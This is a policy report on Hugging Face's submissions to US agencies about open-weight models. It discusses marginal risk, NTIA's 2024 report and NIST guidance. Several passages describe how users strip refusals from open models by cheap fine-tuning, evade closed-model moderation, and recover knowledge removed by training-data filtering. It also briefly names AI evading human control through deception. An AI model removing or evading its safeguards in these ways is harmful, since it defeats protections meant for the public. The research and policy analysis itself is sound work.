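# Hugging Face's submissions to NTIA, NIST and OSTP on open-weight models

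## Why US agencies asked about open-weight models, and why Hugging Face answered

Hugging Face is a US company, founded in 2016, that runs the most widely used platform for sharing artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2022 it has sent written comments to federal bodies that asked the public how the government should handle AI. Much of what it wrote concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This report focuses on its comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). These bodies requested comments under two presidents with very different goals for AI policy, and Hugging Face responded under both.

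### What changes when a developer releases the weights

An AI model takes an input, such as a user's question, and computes an output using its weights, a long series of numbers learned in training. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Other people use it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which sends their queries to those servers and returns the answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer posts the weights online.

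NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden, gives the fullest official account of the difference. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. This takes far less money and skill than training a model from scratch. They can also shrink the model, remove parts of it or merge it with another, all without new data.

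The same access lets a user train away the refusals the developer built in. Users of closed models can get around safeguards too, by wording prompts cleverly or by fine-tuning through an API where the developer allows it. But the developer of a closed model can still screen queries and mix safety examples into the fine-tuning data. NTIA found that these defences do not work reliably on a model whose weights are public.

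Users can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers or on rented machines, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending its records to the developer. For the same reason, the developer cannot see what anyone does with the model or cut off a user who abuses it.

The developer also cannot take the weights back. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but everyone who has downloaded the files still has them and can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users send files directly to one another and no single party controls the distribution. Takedown requests may still have some effect on very large or heavily used models, since these tend to run in commercial data centres, but a small model on a laptop has no data centre operator to contact. Many users value this permanence. Hugging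 Face (2025) told OSTP that critical uses often require a model version that stays the same, which a locally hosted model provides.

### Open weights and full openness

Besides its weights, a model has training data, code, a training procedure and documentation, and a developer can publish any or none of these. In its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA acknowledged that "openness" had no clear or agreed definition and that models range from fully closed to fully open. It also asked whether a model should count as "widely available" once 10,000 or a million entities have it.

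Developers have many options along that range. They can give the weights only to vetted researchers, or release a model in stages over weeks or months so that problems show up before access widens. Licences can forbid certain uses, though NTIA noted that such terms are hard to enforce. A closed model can also be much better documented than an open-weight one.

In its comment to OSTP, Hugging Face distinguished "open-weight" models from "maximally open" ones, whose developers are fully transparent about the training data and process. An outsider who has only the weights can run, test and alter a model, but can only guess at what went into it. Access to the data and training record also lets an investigator look for the source of a fault, which Hugging Face argued supports security certification in critical settings. US policy has mostly concerned the weights, because they are what a person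 needs to use the model or remove its safeguards.

### Marginal risk

Most of the dispute over open weights is about marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing the weights adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already allow. For example, if someone asks an open-weight model how to make a toxic chemical and the answer contains nothing they couldn't have gotten from a search engine or a closed model, the release added no marginal risk in that case. The release does add marginal risk if the person first removes the model's refusals and then gets laboratory guidance that is available nowhere else.

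NTIA adopted this test and reported that commenters generally agreed with it. The agency counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

- it is greater for a model with public weights than for a comparable closed model;
- it is greater than the risk from other technologies and from smaller AI models;
- it comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

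The last condition is there because nobody can recall a released model, so a restriction works best before release. It also means that each release becomes part of the baseline of what "already exists", and the next model, if only slightly more capable, adds little by comparison. NTIA guarded against the crudest version of this reasoning by adding that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another one.

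Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so their findings provide a baseline but little information about the next release. NTIA warned that proof of a danger serious enough to justify restrictions might emerge only after a model with that capability had been released. People who accept the marginal-risk test can therefore still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof while the evidence is missing.

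### Three bodies with little power to compel

None of the three bodies could have banned open-weight models on its own authority. NTIA, part of the Commerce Department, advises the President on telecommunications and information policy. Its job on open weights was to consult the public, write a report and make recommendations.

NIST, also part of the Commerce Department, writes voluntary standards and guidance. Its best-known work on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to finding and handling the risks of AI systems. Voluntary guidance can later become mandatory. In 2023 President Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to build the framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told officials to take steps towards making those guidelines mandatory where appropriate. Companies have a reason to argue over the wording of NIST's drafts because it can end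 up in a regulation or a contract some years later.

OSTP is the White House's science and technology office. It drafts policy for the President, and other agencies carry out that policy with the powers and budgets they have.

A public comment has still less formal weight. When a US agency proposes a binding rule, it must generally answer the significant comments it receives, and a court can strike the rule down if it does not. An agency that is only gathering information has no such duty. NTIA received 332 responses, which it promised to use in its report to the President and put on the public record. OSTP sought its comments through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which limited each organisation to one response of at most 15 pages. The notice committed the government only to taking comments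 "into consideration". Respondents also had to agree that the government could reuse their text without attribution. This makes influence hard to trace, because a line in the final plan may resemble one in a filing without any record of where it came from.

### Two presidents, two sets of questions

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), introduced the category of the "dual-use foundation model". This is a model that

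- is trained on broad data, generally without human labelling;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights);
- applies across a wide range of contexts;
- performs, or could easily be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

Biden gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards still belonged to the category, which matters for open weights because users can remove the safeguards.

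The size threshold had problems from the start. NTIA observed that many capable open-weight models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, which put them outside its remit, and that better training methods let small models catch up with larger ones.

Section 4.6 of the order dealt with open weights. Biden saw "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" in their release, and named the removal of safeguards as one risk. He gave the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, 270 days to consult the public and report with recommendations. The consultation was to cover the risks of fine-tuning, the benefits to research (including safety research), and voluntary, regulatory and international ways to manage both. NTIA published its questions in February 2024 and allowed 30 days for replies.

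NIST's tasks came from other parts of the same order. Section 4.1 required it to supplement its risk framework with a companion document on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and other content. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and for managing the safety of dual-use foundation models. Section 4.5 called for a report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content. Over the following year, work on these tasks produced the drafts that Hugging Face commented on.

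President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He had his advisers review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate, anything that obstructed the new policy. NIST's new guidance fell within that review.

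Trump also asked for an AI Action Plan within 180 days, and OSTP invited comments on it until 15 March 2025. Whereas NTIA had asked dozens of detailed questions about one issue, OSTP asked for the highest-priority policy actions on any AI topic and included "open source development" in a list of about twenty. The plan came out in July 2025 and supported open models. Semafor called that support unexpected in *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025).

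### Hugging Face as a party

By March 2025 Hugging Face counted 7 million users and more than 1.5 million public models on its platform, from university projects to releases by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta. By September 2026 the platform held more than 500,000 datasets and about two million models, according to Deutscher's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). The company also maintains Transformers and Diffusers, free software libraries that many developers use to build and run models.

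Most of Hugging Face's revenue comes from cloud services for teams that develop AI. Customers pay for private versions of the platform or for Hugging Face to run models for them on managed servers. The company therefore has a commercial interest in having many models available to download. Rules on open weights would also affect it directly. A government that wanted to restrict a model's distribution would turn first to the place where most people download models, and Hugging Face could have to remove files, verify users' identities or vet uploads.

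In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia, a much larger company, agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that users would not have to run their work on Nvidia chips. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, as Stan reported in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). The sale has not closed. Nvidia is aiming for the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported on 4 December in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). All the filings listed below predate the agreement.

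Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman signed the 2025 comment on the Action Plan. Hugging Face lists Solaiman as Head of Global Policy in its record of her evidence to the House of Lords in November 2023. On its policy page, Hugging Face describes its policy work as "rooted in the expertise of our many researchers and developers" and as separate from any communications or global affairs department. The company says contributors include its legal team and engineers who work on healthcare, art and model evaluation.

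This is how the company describes itself, but the description has some outside support. In its 2024 questions, NTIA cited a paper by Solaiman on the gradient between closed and open release, and a Hugging Face blog post on licences that restrict harmful uses. Researchers can also be advocates, and the same policy page commits the company to championing "responsible openness".

Hugging Face's first listed comment to a federal agency, in June 2022, was about the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers computing power, data and tools. The filings most relevant to open-weight models and to NTIA, NIST and OSTP begin that September.

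| Date | Requesting body | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | NIST | AI Risk Management Framework |
| June 2023 | NTIA | AI accountability |
| February 2024 | NIST | Its tasks under Executive Order 14110 |
| March 2024 | NTIA | Dual-use foundation models with widely available weights |
| June 2024 | NIST | Draft generative AI profile of the risk framework (AI 600-1) |
| September 2024 | NIST | Draft guidance on misuse of dual-use foundation models (AI 800-1) |
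| October 2024 | Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security | Proposed reporting rule for advanced models and computing clusters |
| March 2025 | OSTP | AI Action Plan |
| April 2025 | NIST | "Zero drafts" pilot, for early versions of AI standards |
| May 2025 | OSTP | National AI research and development strategy |
| September 2025 | NIST | "Zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI |
| December 2025 | OSTP | Federal policy to speed up American science |
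| January 2026 | Energy Department | Federal policy to speed up American science |
| February 2026 | NIST | Security of AI agents |
| March 2026 | Energy Department | Workforce for the Genesis Mission, a federal AI-for-science programme |

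## The March 2024 response to the NTIA

In March 2024 Hugging Face answered NTIA's questions about open-weight models in a 20-page filing. The company accepted that some models need special handling, but argued that the release of weights is a poor way to identify them. It asked for policy that targets particular uses and gives guidelines for both open and closed models.

### What counts as open, and as widely available

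Hugging Face recommended judging openness by at least three components: the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. By that standard, a developer who releases only the weights has opened one of the three components. The company reasoned that decisions at every stage, from choosing data to designing the finished product, affect what a model does well or badly.

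NTIA had also asked how many people must have a model before it counts as "widely available". Hugging Face gave no number. It wanted the agency to consider how varied the people with access are, as well as how many there are. An independent body could grant access to researchers with well-motivated projects, so that people from many fields could study a model that few have downloaded. An API can bring a model to millions of users while its weights stay private. Someone who downloads the weights but lacks the hardware or skill to run them can do little with them.

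Hugging Face uses this distinction to argue that a free chatbot with a huge audience can do more harm in total than a downloadable model that few people can run, even if the chatbot has better safeguards. In its report, NTIA defined an open model by its weights alone.

### When open weights are riskier than an API

Hugging Face set out its risk argument as two lists of conditions. The first applies to every model, open or closed. A model makes a threat worse when

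- it introduces a new way to attack;
- it lowers the overall cost of an attack, by producing content or by spreading it;
- the attackers could not build a model tailored to the job themselves.

Because of the last condition, the company played down the danger from hostile governments, which it expected to prefer models of their own.

The second list concerns the difference that public weights make. An open-weight model can be riskier than an API when

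- the misuse needs fine-tuning that the API does not offer;
- software can easily recognise the malicious content;
- the API's safeguards withstand basic evasion.

The last two conditions describe when an API's defences work. If a filter cannot tell malicious output from ordinary output, or if anyone can get past it by rewording a request, keeping the weights private protects few people. Hugging Face gave the example of code written for an attack, which can look much like legitimate software.

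Suppose someone wants fake sexual images of a person they know. The first list applies because image models let people without editing skills make such images at almost no cost, and few abusers could train an image model from scratch. On the second list, the abuser needs a model that has learned that person's likeness. NTIA found that fine-tuning an open model for this takes only a set of images, whereas the provider of a closed model can more easily restrict such requests. Software can also recognise most sexual images.

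The API's resistance to evasion was weak when Hugging Face wrote its response. In early 2024, people used a closed model to make fake sexual images of Taylor Swift, which spread online. Hugging Face cited the case as an example of how people evade content moderation.

Developers of closed models have tightened their safeguards since March 2024. The leading ones now commonly screen prompts and outputs, monitor accounts for patterns of abuse, and restrict some sensitive capabilities to vetted customers. Determined users still get through, but simple rewording now works less often on the most dangerous subjects. Hugging Face's condition requires only resistance to basic evasion, so these APIs now meet it more often. By the company's test, releasing weights therefore adds more risk today than it did then, provided the other two conditions hold. Little has changed for content that looks harmless,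 such as a well-written scam email, because it contains nothing for a filter to detect.

The fine-tuning condition has its own problem. Many attackers only need a model to stop refusing, not to learn anything new. Researchers cited by NTIA removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while preserving its performance. If that counts as fine-tuning the API does not offer, almost every open-weight model with trained-in refusals meets the condition. If it doesn't, the list omits one of the main ways released weights differ from an API.

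### Which harms Hugging Face put first

NTIA asked which risks were most severe and most likely. Hugging Face ranked non-consensual sexual images and videos first, based on how new, scalable and harmful the abuse is and how much openness contributes to it. It considered the marginal risk of open weights less certain for voice cloning, because hosted services can do equal harm. In January 2024, for example, someone used a proprietary model to fake a recording of President Biden urging people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary.

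NTIA agreed about intimate imagery. It concluded that open models increase marginal risk over both closed models and older tools because they allow faster production in greater volume. This is the report's clearest finding of harm from open weights, but it concerns models too small to meet Biden's definition, which started at tens of billions of parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model that NTIA linked to the abuse, has 860 million. Hugging Face had also said that the most concerning models fell well below the proposed thresholds, and that a developer with moderate resources could train one from scratch.

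The company proposed outside scrutiny of training data, safety by design, and limits on access to the collections of harmful material that people use for fine-tuning. It wrote almost nothing about biological weapons, which it discussed in its later comments to NIST. Its ranking suits harms that are already happening, but gives little help in weighing a common abuse against the kind of rare catastrophe that worries many supporters of restrictions.

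### Why evaluators want the weights

Hugging Face gave four reasons why testing AI models properly requires access to their weights. One is that some tests are impossible or unreliable without it. To measure a model's energy use, a researcher has to run it on controlled hardware. Tests for memorised training data, hidden bias or benchmark questions that leaked into the training set need the model's internal signals or raw output probabilities, which APIs do not consistently provide.

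Developing a new test is also far cheaper on a local model, because researchers have to run the test many times on many variants of a system. Hugging Face's own researchers developed their bias tests for image generators on local models before applying them to commercial products.

The company also argued that developers have different priorities from the people their products affect, and may understate a model's faults without meaning to. Developers choose the metrics, and they sometimes report results for a version other than the one they sell.

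Finally, results that outsiders get through an API are hard to trust or repeat. The provider can replace the model at any time, so two researchers who believe they are testing the same model may be testing different ones. The provider may also alter a user's prompt before it reaches the model, without disclosing the details.

These are good reasons for giving outsiders deep access, but they do not all require public release. NTIA noted comments from the research organisation RAND and from Anthony Barrett arguing that protected access for independent researchers could bring many of the same benefits at lower risk. Hugging Face itself wrote that gating can provide breadth without scale. The strongest arguments for public release are cost and repeatability, since a scientist with a downloaded copy can check someone else's result without permission.

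### The objection to a compute threshold

Biden's order measured models by training computation as well as by parameter count. It required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and it let the Commerce Secretary change that number. NTIA asked whether such a cutoff would remain useful.

Hugging Face objected to any threshold based on a single variable. It argued that training compute is not a robust measure of what a model can do, and that the relationship between the two changes as methods improve and developers respond to the rule. It also questioned how officials would verify and enforce a compute threshold. It did not propose using test scores instead, because it considered the science of evaluation too immature.

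Hugging Face recommended starting with voluntary reporting. It preferred that developers disclose which repeatable evaluations they had run across a range of risks, rather than red-teaming results. This would give regulators experience and encourage better tests. Any mandates would then depend on how people use a model and whether the use is research or commercial. It wanted robust transparency requirements for all commercial products, and extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that rely on extensive cloud computing because of their size or number of users.

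NTIA had new evidence for part of this objection. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat the earlier Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, although only the larger model fell under Biden's definition. NTIA still thought compute was useful as a first step for finding models that deserve a closer look, and listed it among ten factors to consider, along with training data, versatility and the number of people a model affects. That answers much of Hugging Face's complaint, since a rough measure can be good enough for choosing which developers to question even if it is too crude for deciding which models to ban. Voluntary reporting also has a gap, because the developers with the most to hide can decline to take part.

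### What a host can do after release

Hugging Face told NTIA that once a model is public, a platform can add warnings and documentation, steer users towards safer models, gate the files so that people must request access, or remove them. The company said it required documentation for anything on its platform with more than 10,000 downloads.

Hugging Face's example of stronger action was GPT-4chan, a text generator trained on posts from the message board 4chan. The training made the model disproportionately likely to produce harassing text, and Hugging Face acted to limit its use. It took similar action against models built to copy people's voices or likenesses without their consent. In such cases, moderators considered the type of model, its data and how its developer had designed and documented it, as well as evaluation results.

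GPT-4chan was a fairly easy case because anyone who read about its training data could guess what it would produce. A host has much less information for judging a general-purpose model with a dangerous ability that nobody has noticed yet.

Hugging Face argued that platforms can respond more flexibly than the owner of a closed model, who may hesitate to withdraw one that a popular product depends on. But the owner can end everyone's access at once, while a host can only stop further downloads from its own site. The company acknowledged this limit for models shared by torrent, where updates and removals often depend on other ways of reaching users and on action wherever the model is running. xAI had just released its Grok model this way, by posting a torrent link on X. NTIA cited Hugging Face's comment when it explained why removing a model from a platform does not stop copies from spreading.

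### Whether open models keep up

Hugging Face claimed that every recent prominent closed model had been followed by a comparable open one. Its example was OpenAI's closed GPT-3, which was followed in 2022 by two open-weight models, BLOOM from the BigScience research project and OPT from Meta. Hugging Face declined to estimate the usual delay, but expected that neither cost nor trade secrets would confine the best models to a few organizations. It noted that the software company Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive language model for $10 million.

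Other commenters did offer estimates, which NTIA collected:

| Commenter | Estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Open models about 1.5 years behind |
| Unlearn.AI | 6 months to 1 year behind OpenAI's models |
| Stability AI | About 8 months for Llama 2 70B to rival GPT-3.5 |
| Databricks | Not far behind, and the gap may be closing |

By all of the numerical estimates, no open model yet matched the newest closed models of early 2024. The claim was a fair description of what eventually happens, but too strong as a statement about every recent model.

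In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expected the delay to grow. He predicted that training a leading model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, pricing out some developers who release their weights. Leading labs had stopped publishing details of their methods. They were also running short of good public text and turning to private or specially generated data, which rivals would struggle to match. And they had begun to sell small, cheap models, a market where open weights had held an advantage. He pointed to Mistral, which had kept the weights of its new Mistral Large private, though it has released those of later Large models.

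The gap has not widened as he feared. In late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed models on the market. This supports the weaker form of Hugging Face's claim, that an open equivalent follows, though usually after closed developers have moved ahead again. The comparison leaves out models that closed developers have built but not released.

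Hugging Face argued that the short delay before open models match a capability of closed ones showed that closed developers could not keep it scarce for long. NTIA, by contrast, called this delay the "policymaking runway", meaning the time officials have to study a new capability in closed models before it appears in open ones. A delay of months leaves them little time to act.

### How weights differ from open-source software

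Hugging Face compared most risks of open-weight models to those of any other part of a software system, and based much of its case for their benefits on the economic record of open-source software. Withers accepted that open weights help researchers, let companies adapt models and free customers from dependence on one supplier, but he thought the comparison did not hold for security.

Publishing source code lets more people find and fix flaws, which mainly protects the software's users. With a powerful model, much of the danger comes from the user, and publishing the weights increases that danger because a malicious user can remove the safeguards. Humans also cannot read weights as they can source code, so outsiders cannot simply inspect them for bugs, and even a well-understood weakness can be hard to repair.

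Withers also disagreed with Hugging Face about governments. He warned that a state could fine-tune a downloaded model on its own private data about cyberattacks, and that Chinese labs could download models that US chip export controls made hard for them to train. Hugging Face assumed that states would build their own models, but overlooked how much a good starting point would help them. However, Chinese open-weight models have since succeeded, so keeping American weights private would deny China less now than it would have in 2024.

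Stanford HAI's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment on Dual Use Open Foundation Models* (2024) took a position close to Hugging Face's, urging policymakers to amplify the benefits of open models while further assessing their marginal risks. In a comment that NTIA quotes, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and colleagues cautioned that although open weights can help companies that build products on models, they are unlikely to make the markets for computing power and specialised chips less concentrated.

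### NTIA's report of July 2024

NTIA published its report to the President on 30 July 2024. In the accompanying fact sheet, NTIA (2024) presented its recommendations as support for making the key components of powerful models widely available. NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions on weights at that time, and also too little to rule them out for good. It proposed a programme in three steps:

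1. Collect evidence, through research, testing and audits of both open and closed models.
2. Evaluate it against thresholds set for each specific risk.
3. Act when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, by restricting access to models or by other means.

An appendix shows how this might work for weapons. Officials would track how much training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help, and how easily that person could buy the materials. Depending on what they found, they might restrict certain weights, control the materials or do nothing. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

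NTIA cites Hugging Face's comment in eight endnotes to support points about how weights spread, how long open models take to catch up, and how openness affects research and competition. None of these endnotes is attached to the recommendations. Hugging Face is also not among the seventeen commenters NTIA names in support of the marginal-risk approach. The citations show that officials used the filing as evidence on particular points, but not that it changed their conclusions, which many other commenters had also argued for.

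Hugging Face and NTIA both wanted more public money for evaluation and for researchers' access to computing power, and both thought that some harms are easier to stop when a model is used than when it is released. They disagreed about what should be mandatory. Hugging Face wanted reporting to start as voluntary, whereas NTIA recommended that the government require audits of some closed models where it had the authority, partly to learn what open models would soon be able to do. NTIA also wanted criteria for which models should be tested before their weights become public. It kept in reserve a restriction on companies like Hugging Face, under which the government could make platforms remove restricted weights from their sites or offer them only in select cases.

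## The comments to NIST from 2024 to 2026

Hugging Face sent NIST six comments between February 2024 and February 2026. In its June 2024 comment, the company argued that developers should build in safety starting with the training data, not just block bad outputs afterwards. Researchers have since tested part of this idea on open-weight models, whose users can remove safeguards added after training.

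### What Hugging Face wanted in the generative AI profile

The June comment was about AI 600-1, the generative AI companion to NIST's risk framework, which Biden's order had told NIST to write. NIST's draft covered twelve risks, including help with weapons, false answers and energy use, and suggested actions against each. *Hugging Face Comments on NIST AI 600-1* (2024) goes through the risks in turn, supports many of the actions and asks for additions. NIST published the final profile in July 2024.

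The company asked several times for safety by design, most strongly for violent, sexual and abusive content. It wanted developers to curate and document their training data and to test for problems early. It argued that output filters were not enough because people had made deepfakes despite them. It also warned that overzealous filtering makes a model's outputs less diverse and can erase minorities from them. It wanted a ban on systems built solely to create non-consensual content.

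On privacy, Hugging Face asked developers to collect only the data they need and to get people's consent, or at least let them opt out. It cited BigCode, an open research project that trains models on computer code. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code from the training set, and the project promises not to train future versions on it. Hugging Face also opposed a broad duty to license copyrighted training data, which it expected to shut out smaller developers and pay creators little.

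Hugging Face also wanted public benchmarks and leaderboards, and more scrutiny of developers who release a model without comprehensive tests. It proposed an energy rating, like the Energy Star label on appliances, that would cover fine-tuning and everyday use as well as initial training. It asked NIST to set measurement guidelines for different kinds of model, and asked chipmakers and data centres to disclose more.

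More unusually, it proposed that developers state in a model's documentation what the model is for and what it can do, and that any departure from that count as a flaw to report publicly. NIST's AI Safety Institute could coordinate the reports, much as the non-profit MITRE does for software vulnerabilities.

This rule would let people report a fault without first agreeing on whether it is harmful. If a chatbot documented as giving general health information starts prescribing doses, that is a flaw whether or not anyone gets hurt. However, a developer could avoid reports by describing a model's scope vaguely. The rule is also harder to apply to open-weight models, because someone can fine-tune one to stop refusing requests. The new version departs from the original documentation, but the original developer did not cause the change and cannot undo it. Hugging Face did not explain who should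 report such a version.

The company also wrote that downloading models carries a security risk because some common file formats can run hidden code when a user opens them. Hugging Face scans uploads for malware and developed a format called safetensors that removes this risk.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Hugging Face told NIST that the technology of the time posed little realistic chemical or biological threat, because attackers also need materials and laboratory skill. It cited two studies published in January 2024.

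In the first study, OpenAI gave 100 people, half of them biology experts and half students, tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Some could use only the internet, and the others could also use GPT-4. The GPT-4 users scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, RAND had small teams plan biological attacks with or without a language model. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

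Both studies measured whether 2023 models helped people find and organise information. Neither had anyone obtain materials or work in a laboratory, so they did not test the obstacles Hugging Face cited. They supported, however, its narrower point that those models added little to an internet search. Hugging Face limited its claim to current technology and supported NIST's proposals for more research on realistic threats, regular monitoring, and scans of training data and outputs.

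Within a year, leading developers were less confident. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collected several of their statements. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or obtain such weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro could, within months, reach the level of help to novices that it defines as critical.

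These judgements were precautionary and do not show that anyone had built a weapon with a model's help. But they mean that Hugging Face's 2024 assessment cannot be assumed to hold for later models. Open-weight models have stayed only months behind closed ones, so the best of them have probably now reached the general ability of those 2025 systems. General ability is an imperfect guide to how much a model helps with weapons, but users of open-weight models can skip the screening that closed developers rely on.

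Developers of open-weight models that work with biological sequences such as DNA have begun to leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and found that attackers may still be able to recover the missing abilities by fine-tuning a model or extracting information from its internal signals.

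The developers of the model Evo 2 excluded certain viral genomes from its training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes can improve some of its dual-use abilities, which have both legitimate and dangerous applications. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion, so it is hard to tell how much protection the exclusion gave.

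### Does filtering the training data work?

*Deep Ignorance* is the most direct test of this part of safety by design. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on all the data and removed documents related to biological threats from the data for the others.

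A keyword list first flagged suspicious documents, about 8% of the main training set. The strictest filter removed all of them. In a milder version, a second model reviewed the documents flagged in the last stage of training and restored those that looked harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the total compute.

The researchers then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public quiz about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original quiz, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone and added a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

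The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid those safeguards, but it did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models.

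The protection is limited because the whole attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and a capable attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get, noting that the datasets and tests behind their quiz cost more than $200,000 to make.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. An extra safeguard stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. The researchers note that anyone with such a search tool could read the information directly, so the model may add little. Their quiz measured knowledge of facts, not the ability to plan an attack or fix a failed experiment.

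Filtering looks much less effective against the kinds of content that Hugging Face pressed hardest to filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour, and a few examples in a prompt could still elicit it. The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, whereas producing abusive text requires no special knowledge. If so, filtering works best against weapons knowledge, which Hugging Face considered a low risk in 2024. The experiments used only text, so they do not show whether leaving sexual images out of an image model's training data would prevent abuse.

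A newer experiment is less encouraging, even for knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained smaller models after removing the 20% of text with the most medical content. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of these papers, roughly the length of a novel.

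This figure does not directly contradict the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their vocabulary and style, while *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of specific facts. Medicine is also a broad subject, and much of it may have remained in the other 80% of the text. But the gap shows that the apparent strength of filtering depends heavily on what researchers remove and how they measure recovery.

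Glarou and Jaggi also strengthened filtering by using some of the removed documents, at regular intervals during training, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Attackers then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. The advantage was about three times in the smallest model and grew with model size. However, attackers could easily collect two million tokens on a subject as widely published as medicine.

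These results support filtering as one layer of protection against the misuse of specific dangerous knowledge. Filtering makes misuse harder but not impossible. The models tested were all far smaller than today's leading open-weight models, so it remains uncertain how much filtering would help at that scale.

They also strengthen Hugging Face's case for documentation. Several leading developers had said by 2025 that they filtered their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues stopped short of full openness themselves. They published their models and training data but withheld the documents they had filtered out, because a collection of dangerous material would help an attacker.

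### The draft guidance on misuse

In July 2024, NIST's AI Safety Institute released a draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The draft gave developers voluntary guidance on managing the risk that people will deliberately use powerful models to cause harm. Hugging Face filed a response that September.

Supporters of open models worried that the draft made developers responsible for things they could not control. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, objected that developers would have to "micromanage" how others used their models, and that some of the risks had no established safety protocols. The group asked NIST to adopt the marginal-risk standard from the NTIA's report. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Jung, 2024), submitted on behalf of a technology policy think tank, also presented the NTIA's approach as a model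 for NIST.

The first objection is partly fair, but a developer who cannot respond to misuse after release has more reason to look for potential misuse beforehand.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed NIST's draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). But it called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Both can cause harm without a malicious user.

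NIST released a second draft on 15 January 2025. The draft expanded the guidance for other companies in the AI supply chain, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025). This partly answered the complaint that the guidance put too much responsibility on the original developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) welcomed fuller advice on weighing a model's benefits against its risks, and a clearer statement of what the guidance left out, such as bias and unlawful discrimination. On 20 January, while the guidance was still a draft, Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it.

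### Standards for testing and evaluation

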